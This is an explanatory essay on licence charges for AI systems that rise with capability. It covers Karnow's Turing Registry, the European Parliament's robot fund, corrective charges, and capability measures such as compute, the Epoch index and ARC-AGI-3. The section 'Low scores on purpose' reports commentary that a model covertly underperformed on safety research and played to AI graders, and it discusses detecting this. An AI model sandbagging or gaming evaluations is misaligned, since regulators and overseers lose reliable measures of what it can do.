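# Licence charges that rise with the capability of AI systems

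## The idea of charging more for more capable systems

A licence charge is a payment that a developer must make before it may train, release or run an AI system. Some proposals would charge more for more capable systems and use the money to compensate for harm that AI systems cause. The reasoning is that a more capable system can do more damage, and that someone should collect money for the victims before the damage happens. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, set out an early version as an imaginary institution called the Turing Registry, alluding to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

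### The Turing Registry

Karnow, a technology lawyer in San Francisco, wrote about "intelligent agents", which are programs that gather information, make decisions and carry them out without asking again. One example is a software travel agent that learns its owner's habits, deals directly with airline and hotel computers, and books the trip.

Before releasing such an agent, the developer submits it to the Registry, whose examiners ask what it can reach, what it can decide alone and how much supervision it needs. They also ask how likely it is to deal with programs outside the travel business, whether it carries a virus, whether it responds to remote instructions, and how quickly it cancels itself once it has entered another network. The examiners use the answers to quote a premium. Karnow's rule was "the higher the intelligence, the higher the risk", so the developer pays more for a more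 intelligent agent.

"Intelligence" here is shorthand for how reactive and creative a program is and how many different contexts it can handle. Karnow also wanted a high premium for any agent that could interact with a power grid or the controllers of a nuclear plant. The scale therefore combines a program's intelligence with the systems it can interact with, so a simple program with access to a reactor might owe more than a far more intelligent one that can only book hotels.

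Once the developer has paid, the Registry inserts a unique encrypted certificate into the agent. No government compels anyone to buy one. Airlines and hotels simply turn away agents that lack it, and a travel agent that no airline will talk to is useless, so the developer pays. (Programs that copy and rewrite themselves are hard to certify, and for them Karnow would have put the tag on the messages they send.)

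Suppose the agent then blocks out five floors of a hotel over Christmas out of caution. The Registry pays if it establishes that a certified agent was a "cause in fact" of the damage, which roughly means that the damage would not have happened without it. The hotel does not have to prove that the developer was careless, or that this agent was more to blame than the others it was dealing with at the time.

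### Why Karnow expected the courts to fail

Ordinary liability requires more than cause in fact. Every accident has countless causes in that sense, and a court must identify the "proximate" ones, for which the law will hold somebody responsible. The usual test is whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the type of harm that followed.

Karnow applied this test to an imaginary air traffic control system, Alef, made up of a changing set of agents in aircraft, control towers and satellites. Aircraft makers, pilots and controllers wrote some of these agents, and other agents in Alef wrote the rest. Alef handles a new problem by finding an analogy with an old one, and sometimes the analogy is bad. For example, it might infer that collision warnings sound long before any collision is close, and start routing traffic nearer to obstacles than it should.

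Engineers can forbid any such mistake once they know about it, but they may learn about it from the accident. A system with enough prohibitions to rule out every surprise would lose the flexibility it was built for. So everyone expects Alef to fail somehow, without foreseeing the particular failure. Karnow thought courts should then treat the failure like a freak storm, as an event for which no human is liable.

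Blaming the software doesn't work either, because the set of active agents changes from moment to moment. Karnow described the resulting error as "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements". A real case from 1995 shows this better than Alef does. A disk controller that worked well in most circumstances could corrupt data when it ran with IBM's new OS/2 Warp operating system. In Karnow's view, no reasonable person would have predicted the clash, so there was no basis for holding either maker liable.

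The argument about foreseeability claims too much. Karnow conceded that courts redraw the limits of the foreseeable as public expectations change (American bars once bore no liability for customers they saw drive away drunk, and now they may). A judge who describes the harm broadly enough, as "a booking agent made bad bookings", will find it foreseeable. Legislators can also drop the requirement of fault. The argument about tangled causes is harder to legislate away, but it fits a swarm of agents from a hundred authors much better than a model that one company trained and sells, because that company is the obvious defendant.

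An ordinary insurance policy would not have solved Karnow's problem, because payment would still depend on the same legal test. A liability insurer pays when somebody establishes a claim against the policyholder. Property insurance pays without a lawsuit against anyone, but it excludes certain perils, and the insurer and customer then argue over whether an excluded peril was the proximate cause of the loss. Workers' compensation comes closer, since it pays whether or not the employer was negligent, but the Registry would go further and pay on involvement alone.

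Karnow's scheme would not pay for everything. It could cap payments per agent, per site or per event, cover only immediate damage, and perhaps require the damaged site to have had security and backups in place. People outside the network might get nothing. If Alef took over a power supply and caused a brownout in the neighbourhood, the neighbours would have no certified system through which to claim. Karnow expected this gap to shrink as computer networks spread through the infrastructure. It is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to pay for the harm AI does to society, because the losses that worry people most would fall on strangers.

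The whole scheme depends on the claim that agents' behaviour is random in the way insurable risks are, so that the Registry can estimate the risk of failure without predicting particular failures. Life insurers can predict roughly how many people will die next year without knowing who, but they have millions of similar lives and long records to work from, and the Registry would have started with neither. Karnow gave no figures or scale of premiums, and set aside as a technical question whether examining an agent can reveal how likely it is to behave dangerously.

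A quarter of a century later, Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, accepted that a system's features should set its premium but doubted nearly everything else. Lior argued that such a large register would be hard to enforce, that it was unclear who would run it, and that insurers, who know particular trades, were unlikely to cover every kind of AI in a single pool. Lior proposed dividing the register into narrow categories by activity. That would help with pricing, which seems to be the main difficulty, since insurers can pool dissimilar risks if they can price each one. It would help less with general-purpose systems, which do not stay in one category. Lior also distinguished between two obstacles to pricing. The shortage of loss data should ease as people use AI more, but more data will not make a system's decisions less opaque.

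### The European Parliament's robot fund

The next main statement of the idea was the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's own summary. Much like Karnow, they reasoned that robots that learn from their own experience will behave with "a certain degree of unpredictability", and that the traditional rules may then fail to identify who should compensate the victim.

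The remedy started from car insurance. Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to insure against the damage their robots might do. Unlike car insurance, which covers only what people do, this insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain of responsibility. A compensation fund would pay where no insurance existed, and might also serve other purposes. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to the fund could receive limited liability. Each robot would have a registration number in a Union register, so that anybody who dealt with it could look up which fund covered it, who had contributed and what limits applied to property damage.

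Parliament left open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or periodically during its lifetime. The timing matters because a one-off fee reflects what people know at launch and stays the same even if the robot goes on learning and its risk changes. Periodic payments can be adjusted as the risk changes, but only for as long as the payer stays in business.

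The text is more tentative than readers may easily assume. In the body of the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" these options. The statement that compulsory insurance and a fund "should be established" appears only in the annex.

No passage makes the contribution rise with the robot's capability. In the closest one, which is about dividing responsibility among people, the trainer's responsibility grows with the robot's learning capability or autonomy and with the length of its training. Parliament did not say that premiums would rise with that responsibility, though they might well have. It also listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, so Karnow's travel agent, which is pure software, would probably have fallen outside the scheme.

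Parliament offered contributors to the fund limited liability, but it also insisted that, except for property damage, the law should not restrict what victims can recover merely because a machine caused the harm. These positions are easiest to reconcile if the limit applies only to property damage. The fund would then face uncapped claims for deaths and injuries.

Insurers objected on the day of the vote. EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) carried a statement from Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, that singled out a blanket compulsory insurance scheme for robot producers as a concern. Insurers usually welcome compulsory insurance because it brings them customers, so the objection may mean that they doubted they could price robots as a single class.

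The European Parliament returned to the subject in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), asking for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. Members passed it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive but then withdrew it, and Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reported.

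### Fees, premiums and corrective charges

Karnow called the payment a premium, while Parliament spoke of contributions and fees. The choice of word matters because each kind of payment is calculated differently, and the amounts can be far apart.

Suppose that in any year an AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of $20 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, summed over all the losses:

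expected loss = (0.1 × $20 million) + (0.001 × $10 billion) = $2 million + $10 million = $12 million a year.

Five sixths of that figure comes from an event that will probably not happen in a hundred years. This is tail risk, the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones.

An insurance premium starts from the $12 million, which actuaries call the pure premium. The insurer then adds its expenses and a safety margin. The margin matters a great deal here because a fund that takes in $12 million a year cannot pay out $10 billion in its third year. Pooling many developers helps only to the extent that their losses come at different times. If the losses are correlated, meaning that they share a cause and happen together, they can empty the pool at once.

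A cost-recovery fee pays for the regulator's own work. If examining the system costs $3 million in staff and testing, the fee is $3 million, whether the expected loss is $12 million or $1.2 billion.

A corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to others that the person responsible does not already pay for. Because the charge is meant to change a decision, it is based on the additional harm from the next step. Suppose the developer plans an upgrade that would double the chance of the $10 billion disaster, adding $10 million a year to the expected loss. If the developer would otherwise pay none of this, a corrective charge adds $10 million a year to its bill, and the upgrade goes ahead only if it is worth more than that. The charge has this effect wherever the money goes afterwards.

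The threat of lawsuits may not make a developer weigh the full harm of a disaster, because the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell put this problem in a formula, which *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovac 2021) applies to AI. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x grows, and h the harm. Society does best by minimising x + p(x)h, which means spending on care until one more dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. A developer whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and stops at −p′(x)y = 1. It therefore spends too little on care, and spends less the smaller its assets are.

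Suppose the upgrade in the example has gone ahead, and a safeguard costing $4 million a year would cut the chance of disaster from 2 in 1,000 back to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would save the victims $10 million a year on average, so it is clearly worth buying. But a developer with assets of $1 billion would save itself only $1 million a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

If the same developer has to pay a premium on the full expected loss, the safeguard cuts that premium by $10 million, so the developer buys the safeguard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as drawing the expected losses forward and spreading them over time. The insurer has to be able to see the safeguard, or the premium will not fall. The law also has to make the cover compulsory, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against bills it will never pay. Insolvency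 caps what any company can lose, so this problem applies to large companies too, although for a rich one the cap matters only in a large catastrophe.

Trout works for an AI underwriting company and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the evidence cited comes from elsewhere. Studies of environmental liability found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, and compulsory insurance can help there. In theory, though, care costs a company near insolvency less, because it might otherwise lose the money to its victims, and the company could even take too much care. This effect weakens as accidents become less likely, so it provides little reassurance about disasters.

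Karnow gave a different reason for charging in advance, fearing that a court would find nobody to blame, whereas here the court finds the right company but cannot collect. For the large companies that build the most capable systems, the second worry seems stronger because it remains even if investigators can trace every cause. It does not by itself show that a charge is the best answer, and Kovac concluded that lawmakers should regulate safety beforehand.

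*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sorts the possible purposes of a charge on AI into correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and funding oversight. Each purpose calls for a different charge base, the quantity on which the charge is calculated. A corrective charge needs a base that is closely tied to the harm and that the payer can reduce, or it will not change the payer's behaviour. A charge that funds oversight can use a rough measure of scale, such as the computing power used in training. Profit may be the best base for redistribution, because it shows where the gains went.

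The rates also differ by purpose. A corrective rate should follow the marginal cost to outsiders. The other rates need only raise enough for their purpose, and Faivre and Cen would keep them as low as that purpose allows. In the invented example, the regulator needs $3 million, the corrective charge for the upgrade is $10 million, and a redistributive tax could be any share of the developer's profit. No single figure serves all these purposes, but a legislature doesn't need one because it can add a fee for the regulator to a charge for the harm. The purposes can also conflict, because a corrective charge that reduces the risky activity also reduces its own revenue.

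Compensation, the purpose Karnow cared about most, fits awkwardly into this scheme. Faivre and Cen place compensation funds under redistribution, where the rate can be set fairly freely. But a fund committed to paying for whatever harm occurs has to collect at least the expected loss, so its rate has to be set like an insurance premium. The law also has to earmark the revenue for the fund because, as Faivre and Cen point out, a government can otherwise spend it on something else.

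They are less confident about the largest risks and come close to giving up on the corrective rate for them. They call the probability and expected harm of catastrophes from the most advanced systems "inherently speculative", and suggest that taxes on excess profits may suit such risks, while granting that a tax of that kind does not price any particular harm at the margin.

### The working parts

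Any licence charge that rises with capability needs a measure of capability, an estimate of the associated harm, a rate, a fund and a licence. If the measure misses what makes a system dangerous, the estimate will be wrong however good the actuaries are, and so will the rate and the amount in the fund. The licence has a separate role, which is to make developers pay. Karnow and the Parliament both discussed the fund and the licence at length but said very little about the estimate and the rate.

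| Part | What someone has to settle | Karnow | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Which features of a system the charge follows | Reactivity, creativity and range of contexts | Asked the Commission for criteria for classifying robots |
| Estimate | How much harm to expect from a system with those features | Examiners judge it; no method | No method; called on insurers to develop new products |
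| Rate | How much to charge at each level | Rises with intelligence; no figures | No link to capability; no figures |
| Fund | Who holds the money and which losses it covers | The Registry pays without proof of fault, within limits it may set | Insurance, with a fund for uninsured damage and possibly more |
| Licence | What a developer cannot do without paying | Deal with sites that admit only certified agents | Avoid compulsory insurance, where the law requires it for that category of robot |

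## Measuring capability so that it can be charged for

A capability-based charge needs a base that the regulator and the developer can both calculate, which rules out an examiner's impression of how intelligent a system is. The base also needs to stay reasonably close to what makes a system dangerous. No candidate meets both requirements well. Accountants can calculate revenue, but it is a poor guide to danger. Tests of dangerous abilities are a better guide, but their results depend heavily on how the tests are run.

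| Charge base | Who measures it | When the figure is available | An easy way to lower the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with cloud records as a check | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Split one training run into several |
| Effective compute | The developer counts operations and an agency estimates efficiency | Once the agency has published its estimate | Keep better algorithms secret |
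| Combined benchmark index | An outside research group, partly from developers' own scores | Usually around release or later | Report scores from a poor test setup |
| Tests for specific dangers | Mostly the developer | After training | Train the model to fail or refuse |
| Autonomy and reach | An examiner who looks at tools and permissions | At release, and again whenever a customer connects something | Sell the system without tools and let customers add them |
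| Revenue | Accountants and tax authorities | After the year ends | Bundle the system with other products |

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The developer has to plan the run and find the chips beforehand, so it can be billed before the system exists, but a system can't be tested until it has been trained. The total is easy to calculate. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer that reported a tenth of the true figure would have to conceal most of the chips in a data centre.

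More computing power generally makes a model more capable, but so do better algorithms. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposed a fee for every training run above a threshold, rising with the run's effective compute:

effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency factor.

Suppose the factor is 1 this year and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Its effective compute is also 6 × 10^25. By next year algorithms have become twice as efficient, so the factor is 2. If the developer uses the same chips for the same number of days, the run now counts as 1.2 × 10^26, because it produces a model that would have needed twice as many operations a year earlier.

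The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations that some laws use does not adjust for efficiency. It covers every developer that uses that much computing power, even one that wastes it and ends up with a mediocre model, but exempts developers that reach the same capability with less. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after three, and its developer would owe nothing under a charge based on this threshold.

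The fixed threshold would still catch the newest and largest systems as long as frontier developers kept buying more chips. But it could miss a model that can help somebody build a weapon if a smaller company learned to train it with an eighth of the computing power, and that model would still be dangerous.

A threshold in effective compute has the opposite drawback. After ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, it would cover training runs of about 10^23 operations, including those of universities and small firms whose models could do only what other models had done for years. Whether they should pay depends on how much society's defences have improved by then, which a count of operations does not measure.

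The efficiency factor is also hard to estimate. Trout would leave it to a government agency, such as the US AI Safety Institute. The agency could start from the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the rate of algorithmic improvement from models' test scores over time. But this gives an average, so a developer with a secret method twice as efficient as the average would pay on only half its true effective compute. Flaws in the tests would also make the estimate less accurate.

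### Merging tests into one scale

The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the same paper. The index combines scores from 41 tests into a single number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch does this with item response theory, a statistical method used in education to compare pupils who took different exams. Averaging the scores would not work, because nobody runs every model on every test and old tests become too easy.

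Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a test as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from every score it has. Models that have taken several tests link the tests to one another: if models that do well on one test mostly fail another, the second must be harder.

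ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope (0.21 against 0.08). A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. For models at 169 and 174, the formula predicts ARC-AGI scores of 99.3% and 99.8%, which are too close to tell the models apart, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests.

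Those two values are the scores of real models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. Within a week, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

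A charge per point would depend on Epoch's arbitrary choice of scale. Epoch set GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 only to put the numbers in a convenient range. At $1 million a point, the charge would be $150 million for GPT-5 and $174 million for Fable 5.2, which is 16% more. If Epoch had chosen 50 and 30 instead, every model would score 100 points lower, and the charge for Fable 5.2 would be 48% more than for GPT-5, even though the models themselves were the same.

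Charging only for differences between models, say for every point above 150, avoids that absurdity, but somebody must still decide how much to charge per point. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. If that relation still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean tasks about seven times as long every year. The index does not show whether a model that can handle tasks twice as long causes twice the losses, ten times the losses, or no more than before.

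A general score also doesn't show what kind of capability a model has. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. The charge for a model that excelled only at designing pathogens would then be very small. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar difficulty when it added people to the scale. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The post notes that no single index can produce both orderings, so it uses four separate skills. Epoch also publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the cyber scale would probably be the best basis for a charge.

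A more mundane problem is that Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly without a retest. A regulator could deal with that by freezing the index for a year, much as Trout would fix the scale of fees between surveys. Tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% in questions from the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and Epoch rescales scores to allow for it. Google DeepMind funded the method paper and some of its researchers helped to write it, although Epoch owns the index. This is unremarkable for a research tool, but it would look worse if Google's licence charge depended on the result.

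### Dangerous abilities, reach and revenue

Developers already test for particular dangers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has separate assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, alongside OpenAI's own version of the ECI. A charge based on such tests would follow danger more closely than one based on computing power, but developers would be grading the tests that determine what they pay. The tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas Karnow wanted a charge because systems would fail in ways that nobody had foreseen.

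Safeguards complicate the scoring. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, outside testers using the programming interface got a refusal. They could count this as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Some testers therefore measured a mixture of the two models rather than Fable 5 alone.

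A model's refusals should lower its licence charge only to the extent that they would stop a determined user. A thief might well copy the model without its safeguards. Outside testers could not examine the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Unless the law gives the regulator access to unreleased systems, a charge based on outside tests will miss systems that a developer keeps for its own use.

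Reach is the part of Karnow's measure that an exam score leaves out. An agent that can only read a calendar has the same ECI as an identical agent with authority to move a company's money, but the second can cause larger losses. For everyday accidents, reach may be the better guide to danger. But customers usually decide an agent's reach after the sale. The simplest solution would be to charge customers for the permissions they grant and developers for the model.

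Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already report it. It also grows with use, and more use creates more opportunities for ordinary accidents. But a developer that gives away a dangerous model earns nothing from it directly, while a popular writing assistant can earn a lot with little chance of causing a catastrophe. Revenue figures also arrive too late to set a charge that a developer must pay before release.

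### One model, two scores

Even a well-designed test has no single result. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. Its score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups for running the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter.

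OpenAI had traced the cause that summer with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official test software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

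The adapter can raise a model's score more than letting the model think for longer. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that a fair comparison should leave out settings specific to one provider. That is reasonable for ranking models. But the higher score obtained with those settings is more relevant to a regulator setting a licence charge, because the harm depends on what a competent user can get out of the system, and competent users will turn those settings on.

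The table shows how much money is at stake under a hypothetical charge of $5 million for a score below 50%, $20 million from 50% to just under 75%, $50 million from 75% to just under 90%, and $100 million from 90% up. It applies the charge to the standard scores that Faisal gives and to those in ARC Prize's *Results*, a public list with higher figures for all three models.

| Model | Standard score | Charge | Score on ARC Prize's list | Charge |
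|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $20 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | $50 million | 97.72% | $100 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | $5 million | 97.46% | $100 million |

The choice of setup would be worth $80 million to OpenAI and $95 million to Google. (The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put Fable's standard score at 79%, which would not change its charge.) Google would also save $15 million by scoring 0.2 percentage points below the first boundary, so its staff would have a strong reason to look for those 0.2 points.

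A smooth scale would remove the boundaries, but the charge would still depend on the test setup. At $1 million per percentage point, GPT-6.2 Astra would owe $70.3 million on one setup and $100 million on the other. The charge would also stop rising once models reached 100%, however much more capable their successors became. The regulator would have to replace the test every year or so and work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

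### Low scores on purpose

Developers today want high scores, and Epoch warns that some of them optimise their models for particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. A licence charge would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable. OpenAI turned on two settings to raise its score. A company charged for each percentage point could leave both off and still report its result truthfully.

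Models may also hold back without any instruction from the developer, which researchers call sandbagging. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) discusses findings that the model secretly did worse work when the task was safety research. These were research tasks, not a licensing exam, but a model that can hold back on one subject could also defeat a test of that subject used to set a charge. Its good results on other subjects would make the bad result look like a real weakness.

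Later that month Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also listed sandbagging among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra, and judged the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Sandbagging lowers scores and playing to the grader raises them, so an examiner cannot correct for both by adding a fixed margin. This is a good reason not to let one automated test determine a charge of $100 million, although it is one commentator's judgement and does not establish that models recognise a licence test and hold back on it.

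The regulator has some defences. It could base the charge on the highest score anyone obtains with any setup, and pay outsiders who find a higher one. It could also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, since a withheld ability should often reappear faster than a new one would develop. These methods cost little compared with the charge. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best standard run and $19,000 on its best run with the adapter.

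### Changes after certification

Karnow also warned that the program that causes the damage may no longer be the one the Registry examined, because agents would rewrite themselves and send pieces of themselves to other machines. He thought such agents would be very hard to identify, since a digital copy is indistinguishable from the original and a fragment of code may not show whether it came from a certified program.

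Karnow therefore moved the tag from the program to its messages. The Registry would certify only programs that keep the tag on every message, however much they change otherwise. He based this on mutating viruses, which change small parts of their genetic sequence often enough to escape the immune system while the rest stays recognisable.

The tag shows that somebody has paid, but not whether they have paid enough, because a program that has become far more capable since its examination still sends the same tag. A modern regulator could identify models more reliably by recording a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The fingerprint would not reveal every increase in capability, however, because people can make a model much more capable without changing its weights.

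Software around the model is the clearest case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's list. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model reached 99.95% with an outside company's agent software. The company was testing its own product, possibly on easier games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on ARC Prize's list, so the choice of games matters, but it probably can't explain a jump from 30% to nearly 100%.

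The gains are also available to people with very little hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed some of the model's components and stored much of the rest at low precision to make it run on limited hardware. In each game, agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files for later use. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. That is in the same range as GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the games and conditions differ.

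In this system the learning during a game happens in the context and the files, so a fingerprint of the weights would stay the same. Frieder also trained some versions further on records of the agents' earlier attempts. That changes the fingerprint but would hardly affect a fee on large training runs. If the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations and somebody adapted the model with another 10^24, the total would rise by only 0.5%, however much the extra training improved the model. A regulator that looked at the second run alone would find it far below the threshold.

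Trout's fee applies to each training run, so a developer pays the same whether it then runs one copy of the system or a million, although a million copies have far more chances to cause an accident. Copies can also work together. Frieder had several agents independently write and test solutions to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles while another inspected and revised them. Such a team may do what one agent could not, so examining a single agent would underestimate the team's capability. This was Karnow's reason for looking at the entire network of programs.

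One remedy is to add a charge for the computing power used to run a system. Running a thousand agents for an hour would then cost about a thousand times as much in charges as running one, and cloud providers already meter computing power to bill their customers. The charge would miss a model run on a personal graphics card, like Frieder's. It would also be the same for an hour of translating recipes as for an hour of probing a bank's defences, so it could only supplement a measure of what the system can do.

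The charging rules must also specify who pays when an outsider makes a system more capable. If Anthropic's bill rose because another company had published better agent software, Anthropic would be paying for a change it had not made. If the software company had to pay, it might be a small firm unable to afford a charge based mostly on abilities that Anthropic had built. The more practical rule is probably to retest each model every year with the best software then available and bill the model's developer, which can at least expect that others will build such tools. However, the developer of an openly available model may have no income from which to pay, and it cannot recall the copies.

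## Turning capability into an expected loss

To base a charge on a capability score, someone has to convert the score into a sum of money. Karnow expected the Registry to do this in much the same way as insurers, so this section first describes how an insurer prices a risk it knows well.

### Pricing with a record and without one

The insurer needs to know how often claims occur and how much they cost on average:

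pure premium = claim frequency × average loss per claim.

The loading, for expenses and a safety margin, comes on top.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 deployments, each of them one company's use of an AI system, 2% produce a claim in a typical year, and the average claim costs $200,000. The pure premium is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 for each deployment, and a 25% loading raises the price to $5,000. The insurer collects $5 million and expects to pay 20 claims totalling $4 million.

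Some years will be worse, but if the claims occur independently, most years will bring between 11 and 29. A pool ten times as large would usually bring between 172 and 228, a much smaller variation relative to the premiums. This is why insurers like large pools of independent risks.

Suppose that all 1,000 deployments run on the same model, and that a fault in it could cause a single loss of $1 billion. If the probability of this is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which adds $1,000 to each deployment's pure premium. But nobody has seen such an event, so the true probability could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

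| Yearly probability of the shared event | Addition for each deployment | Total pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $4,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $14,000 |

Mistakes about ordinary claims matter much less. If the claim frequency were 2.5% instead of 2%, the pure premium would rise by $1,000. The least certain number can have the largest effect on the price because the insurer multiplies it by an enormous loss.

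If an insurer averages the estimates, the price still depends mostly on how much weight it gives to the most pessimistic one, and it has to rely on expert judgement to choose that weight. Giving equal weight to the three probabilities in the table would add $3,700 to each premium, and 90% of that would come from the highest probability. Ten years without a disaster would only reduce the addition to about $3,500, since even a 1-in-100 event will probably not happen in a given decade.

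### Does higher intelligence mean higher risk?

Capability does not appear anywhere in the premium formula. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a version for AI agents:

expected loss = severity × probability × usage.

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and usage is how much the customer runs the system. (Trout's employer is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The many co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not all endorse every claim.)

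Karnow's rule holds only if greater capability raises the product of these three numbers. Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes per task, and its owner responds by giving it three times as many tasks with twice as much at stake in each. The expected loss triples, because 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. If the owner had used the new model only for the old tasks, the expected loss would have halved.

The evidence so far looks more like the first case. The underwriting company's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years, but the total number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The incident index mixes misuse with malfunctions, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Part of the fall in the incident rate may come from users learning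 where AI works reliably.

The worst incidents seem to have become more expensive. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies. Capability is only part of the explanation, because companies have also put these systems to more consequential uses.

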